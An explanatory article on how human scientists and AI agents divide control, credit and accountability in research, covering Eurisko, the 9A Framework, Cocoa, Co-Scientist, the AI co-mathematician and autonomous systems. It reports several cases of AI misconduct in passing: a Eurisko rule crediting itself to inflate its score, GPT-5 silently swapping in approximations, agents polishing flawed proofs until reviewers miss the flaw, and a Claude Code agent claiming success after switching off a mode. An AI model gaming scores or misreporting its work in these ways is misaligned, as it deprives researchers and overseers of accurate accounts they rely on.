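# Research shared between human scientists and AI agents: who decides, who gets credit and who answers for the result

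## What people and AI agents divide when they do research together

Scientists now run research projects with AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan and carry out many steps with tools, such as running code or searching papers. In a shared project, an agent may propose the hypothesis, run the analysis and draft the paper, while a person sets the goal, picks among the proposals and signs the result. Researchers disagree about how people and agents should split control, who should get credit for the results, and who has to answer for them if they are wrong.

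The problem is older than language models. Eurisko, a program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, searched for useful rules of thumb by varying the ones it had and testing the results. In July 1981 Lenat used it to enter the national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players each spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fight. Players set about fifty parameters for each ship and could have up to a hundred ships. Most entrants brought about twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, but a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

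Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, split the credit for the win "about 60/40%", with the larger share for himself, and wrote that "neither party could have won alone". The program fought simulated battles overnight, for 1,300 hours of computing in all, and drew new design rules from the outcomes. Lenat based his share on his work in the mornings, when he went through the output, threw out rules he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he understood and liked. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them, while he spotted the rest and caught mistakes that would have wasted machine time.

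Lenat gave no calculation for the 60/40 split, so it is hard to say what the percentages measure. He had typed in 146 concepts of the game by hand and supplied the starting fleet, and in the 1981 final he persuaded his opponent to surrender by explaining what one of his ships could do. It is unclear whether he counted any of this in the 60 percent. Eurisko kept a record that might have helped, since every concept had a slot naming the person or rule that created it. But one rule earned a nearly perfect usefulness score by adding its own name to the discoverers of other rules' valuable conjectures, and Lenat had to make a small part of the code off limits to Eurisko to prevent such changes. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson, who had interviewed Lenat about the tournaments, repeated the split as Lenat had stated it.

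Outsiders could not check the figure. Lenat released neither the code nor technical specifications in his lifetime, according to the entry on Eurisko at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. After he died in August 2023, the source code was found in the archives of the Stanford AI Laboratory. The page announcing the find is titled *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?)*, so the tournament material may not be included. Even complete code would not show which rules Lenat deleted on a given morning in 1981, and his estimate depends on those deletions.

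### Working, deciding, getting credit and answering

Part of the trouble is that one percentage has to cover four things: who does the work, who decides what happens next, who gets the credit and who answers for the result. In Eurisko's case, each was divided differently. The program did the simulated fighting and most of the designing, while Lenat decided which rules survived. They shared the credit, and the program even became an honorary admiral in the Traveller navy. Lenat alone answered for the result. If a rival had found an illegal ship in the fleet, the tournament directors would have gone to him.

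Credit is recognition for a contribution, such as a place in the author list. Accountability is the duty to explain a result, defend it, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. That duty takes real work, as shown by the case of A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory for making inorganic materials. In 2023 the team behind it reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, but other scientists disputed both what the products were and whether they were new. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) recounts that, although a machine had run the syntheses, the human team reanalysed the diffraction data by hand and published a correction. It confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses still in the analysis and left four inconclusive. "Novel" now meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science.

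Traditional authorship ties credit and accountability to one name. Readers who admire a paper cite its author, and readers who cannot reproduce it ask the same author why. Because the author stands to gain or lose by the finding, they have a reason to check the figures before submitting them. This arrangement assumes that the person named either did the work or understands it well enough to defend it. That assumption is already less reliable for large human teams, and agents make it even less so, since an agent can do most of the work on a paper and still have no job or reputation to lose.

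Publishing guidance has so far kept accountability with people. Many journals also print contributor roles from a standard list called CRediT, which separates, for instance, analysing the data from writing the draft. These roles show who did what but, as Zheng and colleagues point out, may not show who authorised the important decisions. When a project involves agents, that is often what a reader would most like to know.

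### Who does the work and who may decide

Zheng, Pan and Lan published their 9A Framework in October 2026 as a way of describing such projects. It has nine terms, all beginning with A, in three layers. The first layer covers how a project is organised, and its three terms are the useful ones here. An activity is a piece of scientific work, such as generating hypotheses or interpreting a result. An actor is the person, agent or group that does the work or holds a right to decide. Authority is the right to turn a proposal into a decision that changes the project. (The other two layers deal with how the participants stay coordinated and how to evaluate the whole arrangement.)

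Authority applies to particular actions. One party may have the right to propose an experiment, another to approve it and a third to stop it halfway. An agent's job title therefore does not establish much about its authority. An agent called a "critic" may find a fatal flaw in a plan but have no right to halt it. A proper description of a project lists each activity, who performs it and who may make the decisions that go with it.

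In a hypothetical project, one scientist and three agents look for a drug against a parasite, starting from a library of 40,000 compounds.

| Activity | Actor | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which parasite protein to attack | Scientist | Scientist decides |
| Score 40,000 compounds and shortlist 12 | Ranking agent | Scientist may reject the list |
| Look for toxicity and other objections | Critic agent | Critic may object; only the scientist may stop a test |
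| Pick 3 compounds for laboratory tests | Scientist | Scientist decides |
| Analyse the tests and draft the report | Analysis agent | Scientist approves the draft |

The ranking agent has more influence over the choice of three compounds than the right-hand column suggests, where the scientist appears to run everything. The agent cut the list from 40,000 compounds to 12, which reduced the possible sets of three from about ten trillion to 220, and the scientist chose from what was left. If the agent's scoring favours molecules that resemble existing drugs, an unusual molecule that would have killed the parasite could be ranked 300th. The scientist has every right to choose that molecule, but she will never hear of it. She may also reject the list, but nothing on it gives her a reason to do so.

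An actor can shape a decision without any formal right to make it, by controlling which options and evidence reach the person who decides. An employee who prepares a shortlist for a manager has this kind of influence. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate formal authority from effective influence, drawing on older work about human organisations, including a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole on formal and real authority. The issue is more serious with agents because of the scale. A person could in principle look over a colleague's forty rejected candidates, but could hardly look over 39,988 rejected by an agent.

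Lenat designed Eurisko so that the program always took the next step without being told to. Users could make requests but not give commands, and a typed request went on the program's task list with a very high priority. Formally, the program was in charge of its own research, but in practice Lenat could delete any rule he disliked the next morning.

The last row of the table has a different weakness. It records that the scientist approves the draft, but not whether she can check the evidence or act on any problems she finds. In one case, the analysis agent might deliver its draft late on a Friday with a confidence score of 94 per cent and an "approve" button. The scientist cannot open the raw measurements, and the critic agent's note that two of the test plates look contaminated is in a log that only the agents read. She presses the button. In another case, she might be able to open the measurements,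 see the critic's note beside the claim it concerns, and have the plates repeated or drop the compound.

At a checkpoint, AI agents stop until a person approves, changes or rejects what comes next. Zheng and colleagues call approval substantive when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it up to someone else. Without those means, the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial". Automation bias, the tendency of people to go along with what an automated system suggests, increases that risk. In the research they review, explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together. The scientist who gives approval may also be blamed for an error they had no real chance to catch.

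The framework provides a good vocabulary for finding the empty approvals in a project, but so far it offers little evidence about which arrangements work. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the proposed relationships in real scientific settings, and its own examples are based on published descriptions of three systems. It also concedes that for small, low-risk tasks with easily checked results, the mapping and record-keeping may take more effort than they are worth.

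In their framework, "accountability" means only that contributions, objections and the reasons for decisions stay traceable. A good provenance record, which stores who or what produced each step, from which data and on whose instruction, would largely meet that standard. Such a record would be very useful after a mistake in the drug screen, but somebody would still have to retract the paper.

### From single tasks to whole projects

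Programs took part in science long before 2023, mostly in narrow domains. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data. It also discusses at length Adam, a robot from King's own research that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with physical experiments. Language models widened the range of tasks. In 2023, a system called Coscientist combined them with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry experiments. A year later, The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, carried out a whole computational project. It generated an idea, wrote and ran the code, analysed the output, drafted a manuscript and put it through a simulated peer review.

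The systems of 2025 and 2026 are often teams of agents, designed with a specific role for the human. In the Virtual Lab, which designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19, a human researcher sets the objective and gives high-level feedback, while an agent acting as principal investigator directs discussions among scientist agents. Google's Co-Scientist, which is unrelated to the similarly named 2023 system, has agents that generate, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, and a scientist selects which ones to test in experiments. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, links hypothesis generation and data analysis to experimental biology. AutoResearchClaw, from 2026, lets users choose among modes that differ in where and how often people step in.

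Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, concludes that the scientist's part can now shrink largely to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Much everyday use is more modest. In a large survey at two German research organisations, which Zheng and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers said they used AI mainly to speed up their work. Longer stretches of agent work bring a problem that single tasks rarely had. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzles to Paradigms*, argue that a system can deliver a seemingly correct output and lose the provenance, the disagreements and the human accountability along the way. They classified published systems and benchmarks and worked through a hypothetical example, so they can warn about what current tests could miss but not say how often it happens.

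### Two positions on control and three on accountability

When a program did a single task, there was little to argue about, because a person asked, the program answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. A whole project contains hundreds of decisions, and someone has to choose which ones people make. One position is that people and agents should share decisions throughout. The lead then passes between them, which researchers call mixed-initiative work, and the person can steer, meaning change the project's direction while it runs. Others favour the autonomous run, in which agents work from a starting instruction to a result with no human decisions in between, and people then examine the result.

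There are three positions on accountability, and they differ on whether it should stay tied to credit, as it traditionally has been. The most conservative keeps the tie and reserves both authorship and accountability for people, however much of the work the agents did. The second would loosen the tie by crediting the machine's part openly in the paper and deciding separately who must answer for the result. The third bases responsibility on judgment and control, so whoever shaped a decision, or could have changed it, should answer for it. Before deciding how much of the error in the drug screen is the scientist's responsibility, one would then ask who set the ranking agent's scoring rule and whether she could have opened the measurements that Friday.

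## The case for sharing decisions throughout the project

Agents can now do a lot of scientific labour quickly, such as reading two hundred papers or trying thirty versions of an analysis overnight. But somebody still has to notice when the best-scoring version answers a dull question, or when a surprising result looks like a bug. Supporters of shared control think research is now short of this kind of judgment. They want people to be able to redirect a project at any stage, while agents do most of the work in between.

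Much of a scientist's judgment only comes out in response to partial results, so she can't put all of it into the starting instruction. In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) describe an expert who used GPT-5 to build a simplified model of how thermonuclear burn starts and spreads. GPT-5 turned the expert's concept into equations and working code, but it also replaced full numerical solutions with coarse approximations without mentioning it, and the expert had to catch and reject them. A starting instruction could have ruled out these approximations only if the expert had anticipated them.

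Sharing decisions also takes effort, which can outweigh the benefits. Emami and colleagues write this trade-off as U = CA − CD. CA, the collaboration advantage, compares the team's performance with that of its best member, and CD covers the messages, coordination and mental effort that working together requires. They expect CD to exceed CA where a computer can check the results, or where training data is plentiful, as in protein structure prediction. The case for sharing is therefore strongest in open-ended work that needs expert judgment. The formula is only a toy model, and they acknowledge that experiments have rarely found a team of people and AI outperforming its best member.

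### Discovery programs of the 1990s

The argument for sharing decisions predates language models. In *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, Langley (1998) recommended human intervention as the best way to use discovery programs, although critics used to count it against them. He supported this with seven published discoveries and described the part people played in each.

Mechem, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example. A chemist entered the substances that went into a reaction and the ones that came out, and the program searched for the simplest series of steps that could connect them. The chemist then used a graphical interface with more than a hundred kinds of constraint to rule out anything implausible, and ran the search again. They repeated this until they had no objections left.

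By 1999, experience with Mechem and similar programs had led to some practical advice for people building such tools:

- Search the whole space of possibilities, because people cannot, and they often mistake the first good answer for the only one.
- Report the simplest solutions first.
- Search among things that users already understand, such as reaction steps.
- Let users add what they know as they go, and never report a solution that conflicts with it. (For programs that rely on data instead of expert knowledge, the advice was to use plenty of data or, failing that, to run statistical checks on shuffled data.)

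This division of labour works well when the person can turn an objection into a rule. A chemist can tell Mechem that a certain intermediate substance is impossible. The objection that a mechanism is correct but of no interest to anyone would be much harder to express as a rule.

### When an agent should act, ask or wait

Mechem and the chemist took turns, so the program never had to decide when to involve a person, but an agent that works for hours has to make that decision. Eric Horvitz gave a rule for it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), although he was writing about office software. His test program, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user about it, or do nothing.

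The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its value if the user wants the action and its value if they do not, weighted by how likely each case is.

In the hypothetical drug screen, suppose the analysis agent suspects that two test plates are contaminated. It could repeat them straight away, ask the scientist, or leave the matter until she raises it. These values are purely illustrative:

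| Option | She wants the plates repeated | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 |

Acting is worth little if she does not want the repeat, because it uses up compound and laboratory time. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, since it always costs her some attention, but it is never a disaster either. If p is the probability that she wants the plates repeated, the expected utilities are:

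- Act: 1 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p
- Ask: 0.8 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p
- Wait: 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1p = 0.1 + 0.9p, which gives p = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The agent should therefore wait when p is below 0.43, ask when it is between 0.43 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

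If asking is impossible, there is a single threshold. Let W be the loss from an unwanted action, meaning the value of waiting minus the value of acting when she does not want the repeat. Let M be the loss from a missed one, meaning the value of acting minus the value of waiting when she does. Acting and waiting are equally good when pM = (1 − p)W, so the threshold is

p* = W / (W + M).

In the example, W is 0.9 and M is 0.6, so the agent should act when it is more than 60 per cent sure that the action is wanted. If an unwanted action did nine times as much harm as a missed one, the agent would have to be 90 per cent sure.

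The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed one is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. Questions are also more disruptive at some times than others. If the scientist is finishing a grant application, both values for asking might fall by 0.2. Asking is then never the best option, and the agent switches directly from waiting to acting at 0.6. Between 0.6 and 0.75, it therefore acts without permission where it would otherwise have asked.

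LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user do the rest. The analysis agent could similarly repeat one plate instead of two when it is unsure.

### Why the values are hard to set in research

LookOut's task was easy by comparison. Its designers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from whether users opened the calendar soon after reading a message. It only had to predict whether the user wanted an appointment, and that prediction could usually be checked within minutes. At worst, a mistake left the user with a window to close.

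In research, the value of an action may be unclear for months, and even a failure can be useful. One mathematician who used Google's AI co-mathematician was glad that it had quickly led him to a dead end, because he could easily have spent a week on the idea. The harm from a mistake also depends on what follows it. If an agent cleans a dataset the wrong way and forty later analyses use the result, the mistake spoils all forty, which the agent could not have predicted when it chose the method.

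The probability p is also a problem, because using it means assuming that the scientist already knows what she wants and the agent only has to guess it. In open-ended work, she may not know until she sees some results. The agent also has to notice a decision before it can weigh the options, and a choice such as how to clean the data may look routine.

Emami and colleagues tested whether an agent based on GPT-5-mini knew when to ask for help on ten research tasks, each running from an idea to a finished report. When they gave the agent a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to seek feedback, it asked one question. It otherwise made assumptions, even when resources it badly needed were unavailable. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, of which about 4 per cent sought a correction. Its score fell from 0.39 with no question tool to 0.36 with the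 tool and 0.24 with compulsory questions. But the only reply was an automatic message telling the agent to carry on, so the experiment did not test the value of real answers. It also covered only one small model.

Horvitz let LookOut's users skip the calculation and set the thresholds themselves. A laboratory could do the same with a fixed rule, such as a checkpoint before any experiment that costs more than £500. This is easy to follow, but it won't cover the decision about data cleaning, which costs little.

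### Four places to step in

Most systems avoid the timing problem by fixing in advance where a person can intervene. In August 2026, Emami and colleagues reviewed AI systems for scientific discovery and sorted a representative set of 19 by their main channel for human feedback.

In the largest group, which has seven systems, a person supplies a research question and gives feedback on the final product. The second version of The AI Scientist works this way, as does Kosmos, another system that aims to automate discovery. This is close to an autonomous run, and the person judges the result after the agents have spent the time and money.

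Four systems take feedback between phases, for instance after the literature review or before the experiments. Often the scientist can only give an overall verdict at these points, but Denario lets them edit the stored text that one phase passes to the next. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also lets the scientist intervene between research rounds, when they can accept, edit or replace the next hypothesis.

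Another four systems take feedback on the plan. With Organa, a robotic assistant for chemistry experiments, the scientist criticises the plan before the work begins, while MAPPS requests approval for each step. Similarly, in *MathCoPilot* (2026), the mathematician chooses and edits a proof strategy in a shared blueprint, and can hand any single claim in it to an agent to prove.

The last four let a person interrupt the agents while they are working. In FreePhDLabor, a person can stop the run and write a correction into the agents' lasting memory. Emami and colleagues consider this the highest level of human control, because the person does not have to wait for a gate. But either somebody has to be watching or the agent has to recognize when it needs help, and their own experiment suggests that agents do not yet recognize this reliably.

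People who favour shared decisions usually want the plan and interruption channels. These are also the most demanding channels, because a scientist who can intervene at any point has to keep up with what the agents are doing.

### Cocoa: a plan that both sides can edit

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is one attempt to make that manageable. The researchers began by interviewing nine PhD students about how they planned research. The students wanted help finding and understanding literature, but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One was not sure they wanted to automate reading and tinkering, because those gave them their ideas. Another worried about no longer feeling that the work was theirs.

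Cocoa puts the agent inside the document where a researcher keeps project notes. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent suggests several plans for answering it.
2. She picks a plan, which appears in the document as a list of steps that she can rewrite, delete or add to.
3. She assigns each step to the agent or to herself. She might leave a broad search to the agent and choose the key papers to start from herself.
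4. She runs the whole plan or one step at a time. The agent stops when it reaches a step that belongs to her.
5. She opens the output of a finished step, such as a list of papers, removes the irrelevant ones and adds any the agent missed. Later steps use her corrected list.
6. If the results change her mind, she rewrites a step. Cocoa then replaces any later steps that no longer make sense.

When the plan is complete, the agent adds the result to the document below the plan. The design borrows from computational notebooks, in which programmers run a piece of code, look at the output and revise the code before going on.

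Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat interface in a study of 16 researchers, all in computer science or related fields. Both systems used the same agent, built on GPT-4o, and the participants worked on questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. The extra controls did not make it significantly harder to use (4 for Cocoa, 4.5 for chat). But both had a median rating of 3.5 for how useful and insightful their output was.

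Participants also spent less of the session inspecting output in Cocoa than with chat (33.6 per cent compared with 54.1 per cent). They spent more of it working on the agent's output (15.2 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent), although the Cocoa figure includes doing their own steps. In Cocoa, they edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans and reassigned 15, so they left most of the agent's proposals as they were.

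These results are encouraging evidence that researchers will use finer controls if they have them, but weaker evidence that the research gets better, since participants did not rate the output more highly. Feng and colleagues suggest that the output's usefulness depended on things outside their control, such as how much a participant had already thought about the question. They also acknowledge that a comparison with chat cannot separate the benefit of an editable plan from the benefit of running it step by step.

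Seven of the participants then used Cocoa on their own projects for a week. In the lab, most people had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week, the seven kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading, experiments and the development of arguments. One participant often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation, and they did not trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Seven volunteers are too few to settle much, but they kept the kind of work that advocates of shared decisions think people should keep. *Mixed-Initiative Methods for Verifiable, Controllable Creation in Scientific Research*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, similarly concludes that scientists doing creative work benefit more from AI suggestions when they can verify and steer them.

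### Where the scientist steps in

Three better-known systems give the scientist quite different positions, even though all of them involve a person and a team of agents.

| System | Before the agents start | While they work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Sets the objective | Steers between rounds | Selects hypotheses to test |
| Virtual Lab | Sets the objective | Gives high-level feedback | Has the designs tested in a laboratory |
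| AI co-mathematician | Discusses and approves the goals | Can redirect the work at any time; agents ask for help when stuck | Checks and revises the write-up |

In Google's Co-Scientist, the agents' hypotheses compete in a tournament, and the scientist can comment between rounds. Emami and colleagues therefore classify it as a system with feedback between phases. The scientist can change what the agents look for in the next round, but most of the comparisons between hypotheses happen without her.

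The Virtual Lab gives even more of the direction to agents, since one acting as principal investigator sets the agenda and puts together the strategy. Others specialize in immunology, biology and machine learning, and a critic looks for errors. In the nanobody project, the agents built a procedure that started from four known nanobodies, proposed mutations and used three existing programs to evaluate them, producing 92 designs. In laboratory tests, a mutant of one nanobody became able to bind to two recent variants of SARS-CoV-2, and a mutant of another became able to bind to one of them. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* presents this as evidence that such systems can work "autonomously". Because a human researcher guided the project, it could also count as collaboration.

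The AI co-mathematician comes much closer to the ideal of shared decisions. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose coordinating agent first asks the mathematician what they want to prove. It then drafts a research question and goals, and starts work only when the mathematician has approved them. Other agents pursue the goals in parallel. The mathematician can message the coordinator at any time to suggest a method or open a new line of work. If the agents stall, the coordinator explains the problem and asks for help.

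The topologist and group theorist Marc Lackenby used it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions in group theory. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the relations between them. The problem asks whether every finite group has a finite presentation in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system set some agents to prove the claim and others to disprove it. It first returned a proof that it had marked as wrong because a reviewing agent had found a gap. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was clever, and when he read the reviewer's criticism he realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system used his correction to write a complete proof that the answer is yes. Lackenby then generalised the proof and sent it back for a final review.

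This example strongly supports sharing control. If the system had returned only successful results, Lackenby would never have seen the failed proof. He also knew enough to use it, and he told the developers that the system works best when the user knows the area. But this is one success from a small group of early users, and Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues report that others found the system less effective for their work.

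The agents call on the mathematician when they cannot satisfy the reviewing agents. Occasionally, though, an agent that cannot repair a flawed argument keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. The agents then have no reason to ask for help, so the mathematician, who could step in at any time, gets no sign that it is necessary and receives a bad proof that looks finished.

The system can also work alone. For a test on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard research-style problems, the developers removed the opening conversation and all later human input, and the system solved 23 of 48. Each problem has a precise question and a checkable answer, so most of the decisions Lackenby made were unnecessary in this test.

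### Whether better agents would still need guidance

Some AI safety researchers want a separate research programme on how people can guide agents. They distinguish work with a clear goal, such as making a program run faster, from open-ended work, such as finding out why a result seems odd. A person can test whether the agents have met a clear goal. Open-ended work may have no such test, and a swarm of agents can follow dozens of lines of inquiry at once, so the person has to judge which ones they pursued and which they ignored.

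The programme would study how to get accurate records of what agents did, how to present them so that a person can act on them, and what working habits help. Its supporters worry that if people only review finished work, they will look like a bottleneck and companies will eventually remove them. They also have practical problems in mind. In one experiment, a researcher was trying to subvert the automatic mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, and the agent reported success. Several turns later, the researcher grew suspicious, searched the long transcript and found that the agent had just switched the mode off. The same researcher had got into the habit of accepting one of the next steps the agent offered. Moving the "do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top might be enough to weaken that habit.

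One critic objected that agents would need no special tools if they had good taste and were faithful to the researcher's aims. If an agent has found something that matters more than the original goal, departing from that goal can be the whole point of research. The critic also thought that tools built around current models' failures tend to become obsolete quickly. Supporters reply that researchers differ in how they approach a problem, and that nobody would hire a scientist and leave them unchecked for months.

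The objection is serious for anyone who defends shared control only because people have better judgment. If agents acquire that judgment, much of Cocoa becomes a convenience for people who enjoy doing the work. But the objection also assumes that the agents are faithful, and the researcher with the Claude Code transcript could find out whether the agent had been faithful only by searching the transcript.

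## The case for long autonomous runs checked at the end

People who favour long autonomous runs think it usually isn't worth a researcher's trouble to follow what an agent does, which can mean searching a long transcript. They think she should put her effort into testing the result.

Agents already do more work than people can follow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who wanted to follow her share would have about 25 hours of activity to watch each day.

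*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) supports long autonomous runs and describes a system that runs many research projects at once. It warns of a "101st-paper trap", in which someone reads the first hundred papers in a field and has a natural next idea that the 101st already contains. AGON's agents therefore read widely before they propose anything. They then pursue many ideas and experiments in parallel, with one agent producing each piece of work and another looking for flaws in it. A dispatcher agent decides which project moves next, and it ran for a month without human intervention. That is good evidence that the system can keep running, but the papers it produces could still be mediocre.

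### What each approval costs

Pausing for people slows everything down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up part of a process. If agents speed up a share f of a project by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

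1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a project takes ten days, and agents can do nine days of the work 20 times faster. Their part shrinks to 0.45 days, but humans still need a day for the rest, so the project takes 1.45 days, a speed-up of about 7 times. Even infinitely fast agents could raise that only to 10 times, so going much faster requires cutting the day of human work.

A checkpoint can also delay the work for much longer than it takes to read the request. If the agents finish a stage at seven in the evening and the scientist looks at it at nine the next morning, they sit idle for 14 hours awaiting a decision that may take her ten minutes. With fifty projects and five checkpoints in each, those ten-minute decisions add up to almost 42 hours, a full working week.

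Removing checkpoints during a run saves time only if the final check takes less time than the checks it replaces. An early mistake can also waste the whole run. The case for long autonomous runs is therefore much stronger when a computer can do the checking.

### Research that comes with a test

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the ways of verifying a result. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical measurements. Human judgment and a model's opinion of its own work are near the bottom. Roughly, this sorts research as follows:

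| Kind of research | Test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof assistant checks every step | Whether the formal statement matches the question they had in mind |
| Algorithm design | A program runs each candidate and scores it | Whether the score measures what matters |
| Experimental chemistry and biology | A laboratory measurement | How to interpret the measurement |
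| Choosing questions, reviewing literature, explaining results | No reliable automatic test | Almost everything |

FunSearch is a good example of the second row. A language model proposes programs, and an evaluator runs them and keeps only the ones that score well. Ding and colleagues credit it with real mathematical advances. A scientist would miss little by not watching the failed proposals, because the evaluator rejects them more reliably than she would.

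A model's opinion is a poor substitute for an evaluator like this. In the paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, GPT-4 graded the results but could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Physical tests are better but slower, and the dispute over A-Lab's compounds was partly about how to interpret the measurements.

Research on AI itself often only partly belongs in the second row. Agents can run the code and read off a score, but a correct score may not support the claim in the paper. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that fed their own results back into further rounds of research. Seven only re-ran experiments mechanically, and an eighth was claimed to do more, but without an outside check. The ninth, the only one with external validation inside the loop, predates language-model agents. These counts are approximate because the people classifying the systems agreed less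 about autonomy than about which files the developers had released.

Reproducing published work is easier to test. On CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and must reproduce its results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems scored roughly 20 per cent in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. However, the correct answers exist before the agent starts, which is not true of new research.

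### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tried agents on new research that still has a score. In an experiment of April 2026, which The Next Web describes, nine agents worked on a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. The problem was how to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The measure was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

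(score with the method − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. The agents recovered 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's score and the best possible one, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent. If the weak model scored 60 and the best possible score was 80, the agents would have reached about 79 and the human researchers about 65.

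This result is impressive, and autonomy should do well on this kind of problem, because the agents could try a method, get a score and try another without waiting for approval. It is weaker evidence about how agents and people compare in general, since the nine agents and two people did not put in the same effort, and people may be better at choosing problems that have no score yet. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues covered ten target failures and 28 human researchers in their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, but they do not treat their result as a direct comparison either.

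### How an end-to-end system works

The AI Scientist-v2, from Sakana AI, covers the whole route from a topic to a manuscript. Yamada and colleagues described it in 2025. A run goes roughly like this:

1. A person supplies a broad topic. The system proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new.
2. It writes a simple working experiment for one idea.
3. It produces several variants of the code and runs them. It repairs the ones that crash and branches out from the ones that work, so the attempts form a tree.
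4. A managing agent chooses the best attempt and uses it to start the next stage. After the first working version, the system tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and then removes components one at a time to see which of them matter.
5. It plots the results and writes the paper, while a model that can read images criticises the figures.

A mixed-initiative system would probably stop at step 4 and ask a person. In this setup the managing agent decides, so a bad early choice shapes everything that follows. A person returns at the end to decide whether the paper is any good and what to do with it.

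Kosmos, from FutureHouse, starts with an objective and a dataset. Over a run of up to 12 hours, some agents analyse the data while others search the literature. They share their findings through a structured summary of the project, which they update after each cycle and use to choose the next tasks. Mitchener and colleagues reported in 2025 that in an average run the agents executed 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final report links to the code or paper behind it, which gives the scientist a place to start checking.

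Independent scientists judged about 79 per cent of the statements in a sample of Kosmos reports to be accurate. Accuracy was about 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82 per cent for those based on literature, but only 58 per cent for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation. This fits the ranking of tests well. Kosmos is weakest where code cannot determine whether a statement is correct, and a scientist who read only the conclusions would read the least reliable part of the report.

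### Human input in the papers that passed review

In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by The AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI but not which ones. One manuscript scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it as planned.

The system wrote the code and text, but people chose the topic to suit the workshop, selected promising ideas and picked the manuscripts to submit. If a system writes twenty papers and people submit the best three, the reviewers judge only those three, and the other seventeen may be very poor. Workshops also tend to accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does.

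Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, had a higher success rate. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, reviewers for an AI conference in April 2025 accepted three of Carl's four papers, which had "varying levels of human input", without knowing who had written them. Autoscience says people told Carl whether to continue or stop at certain points, corrected citations and formatting, and manually transferred text to models that Carl could not yet call by itself.

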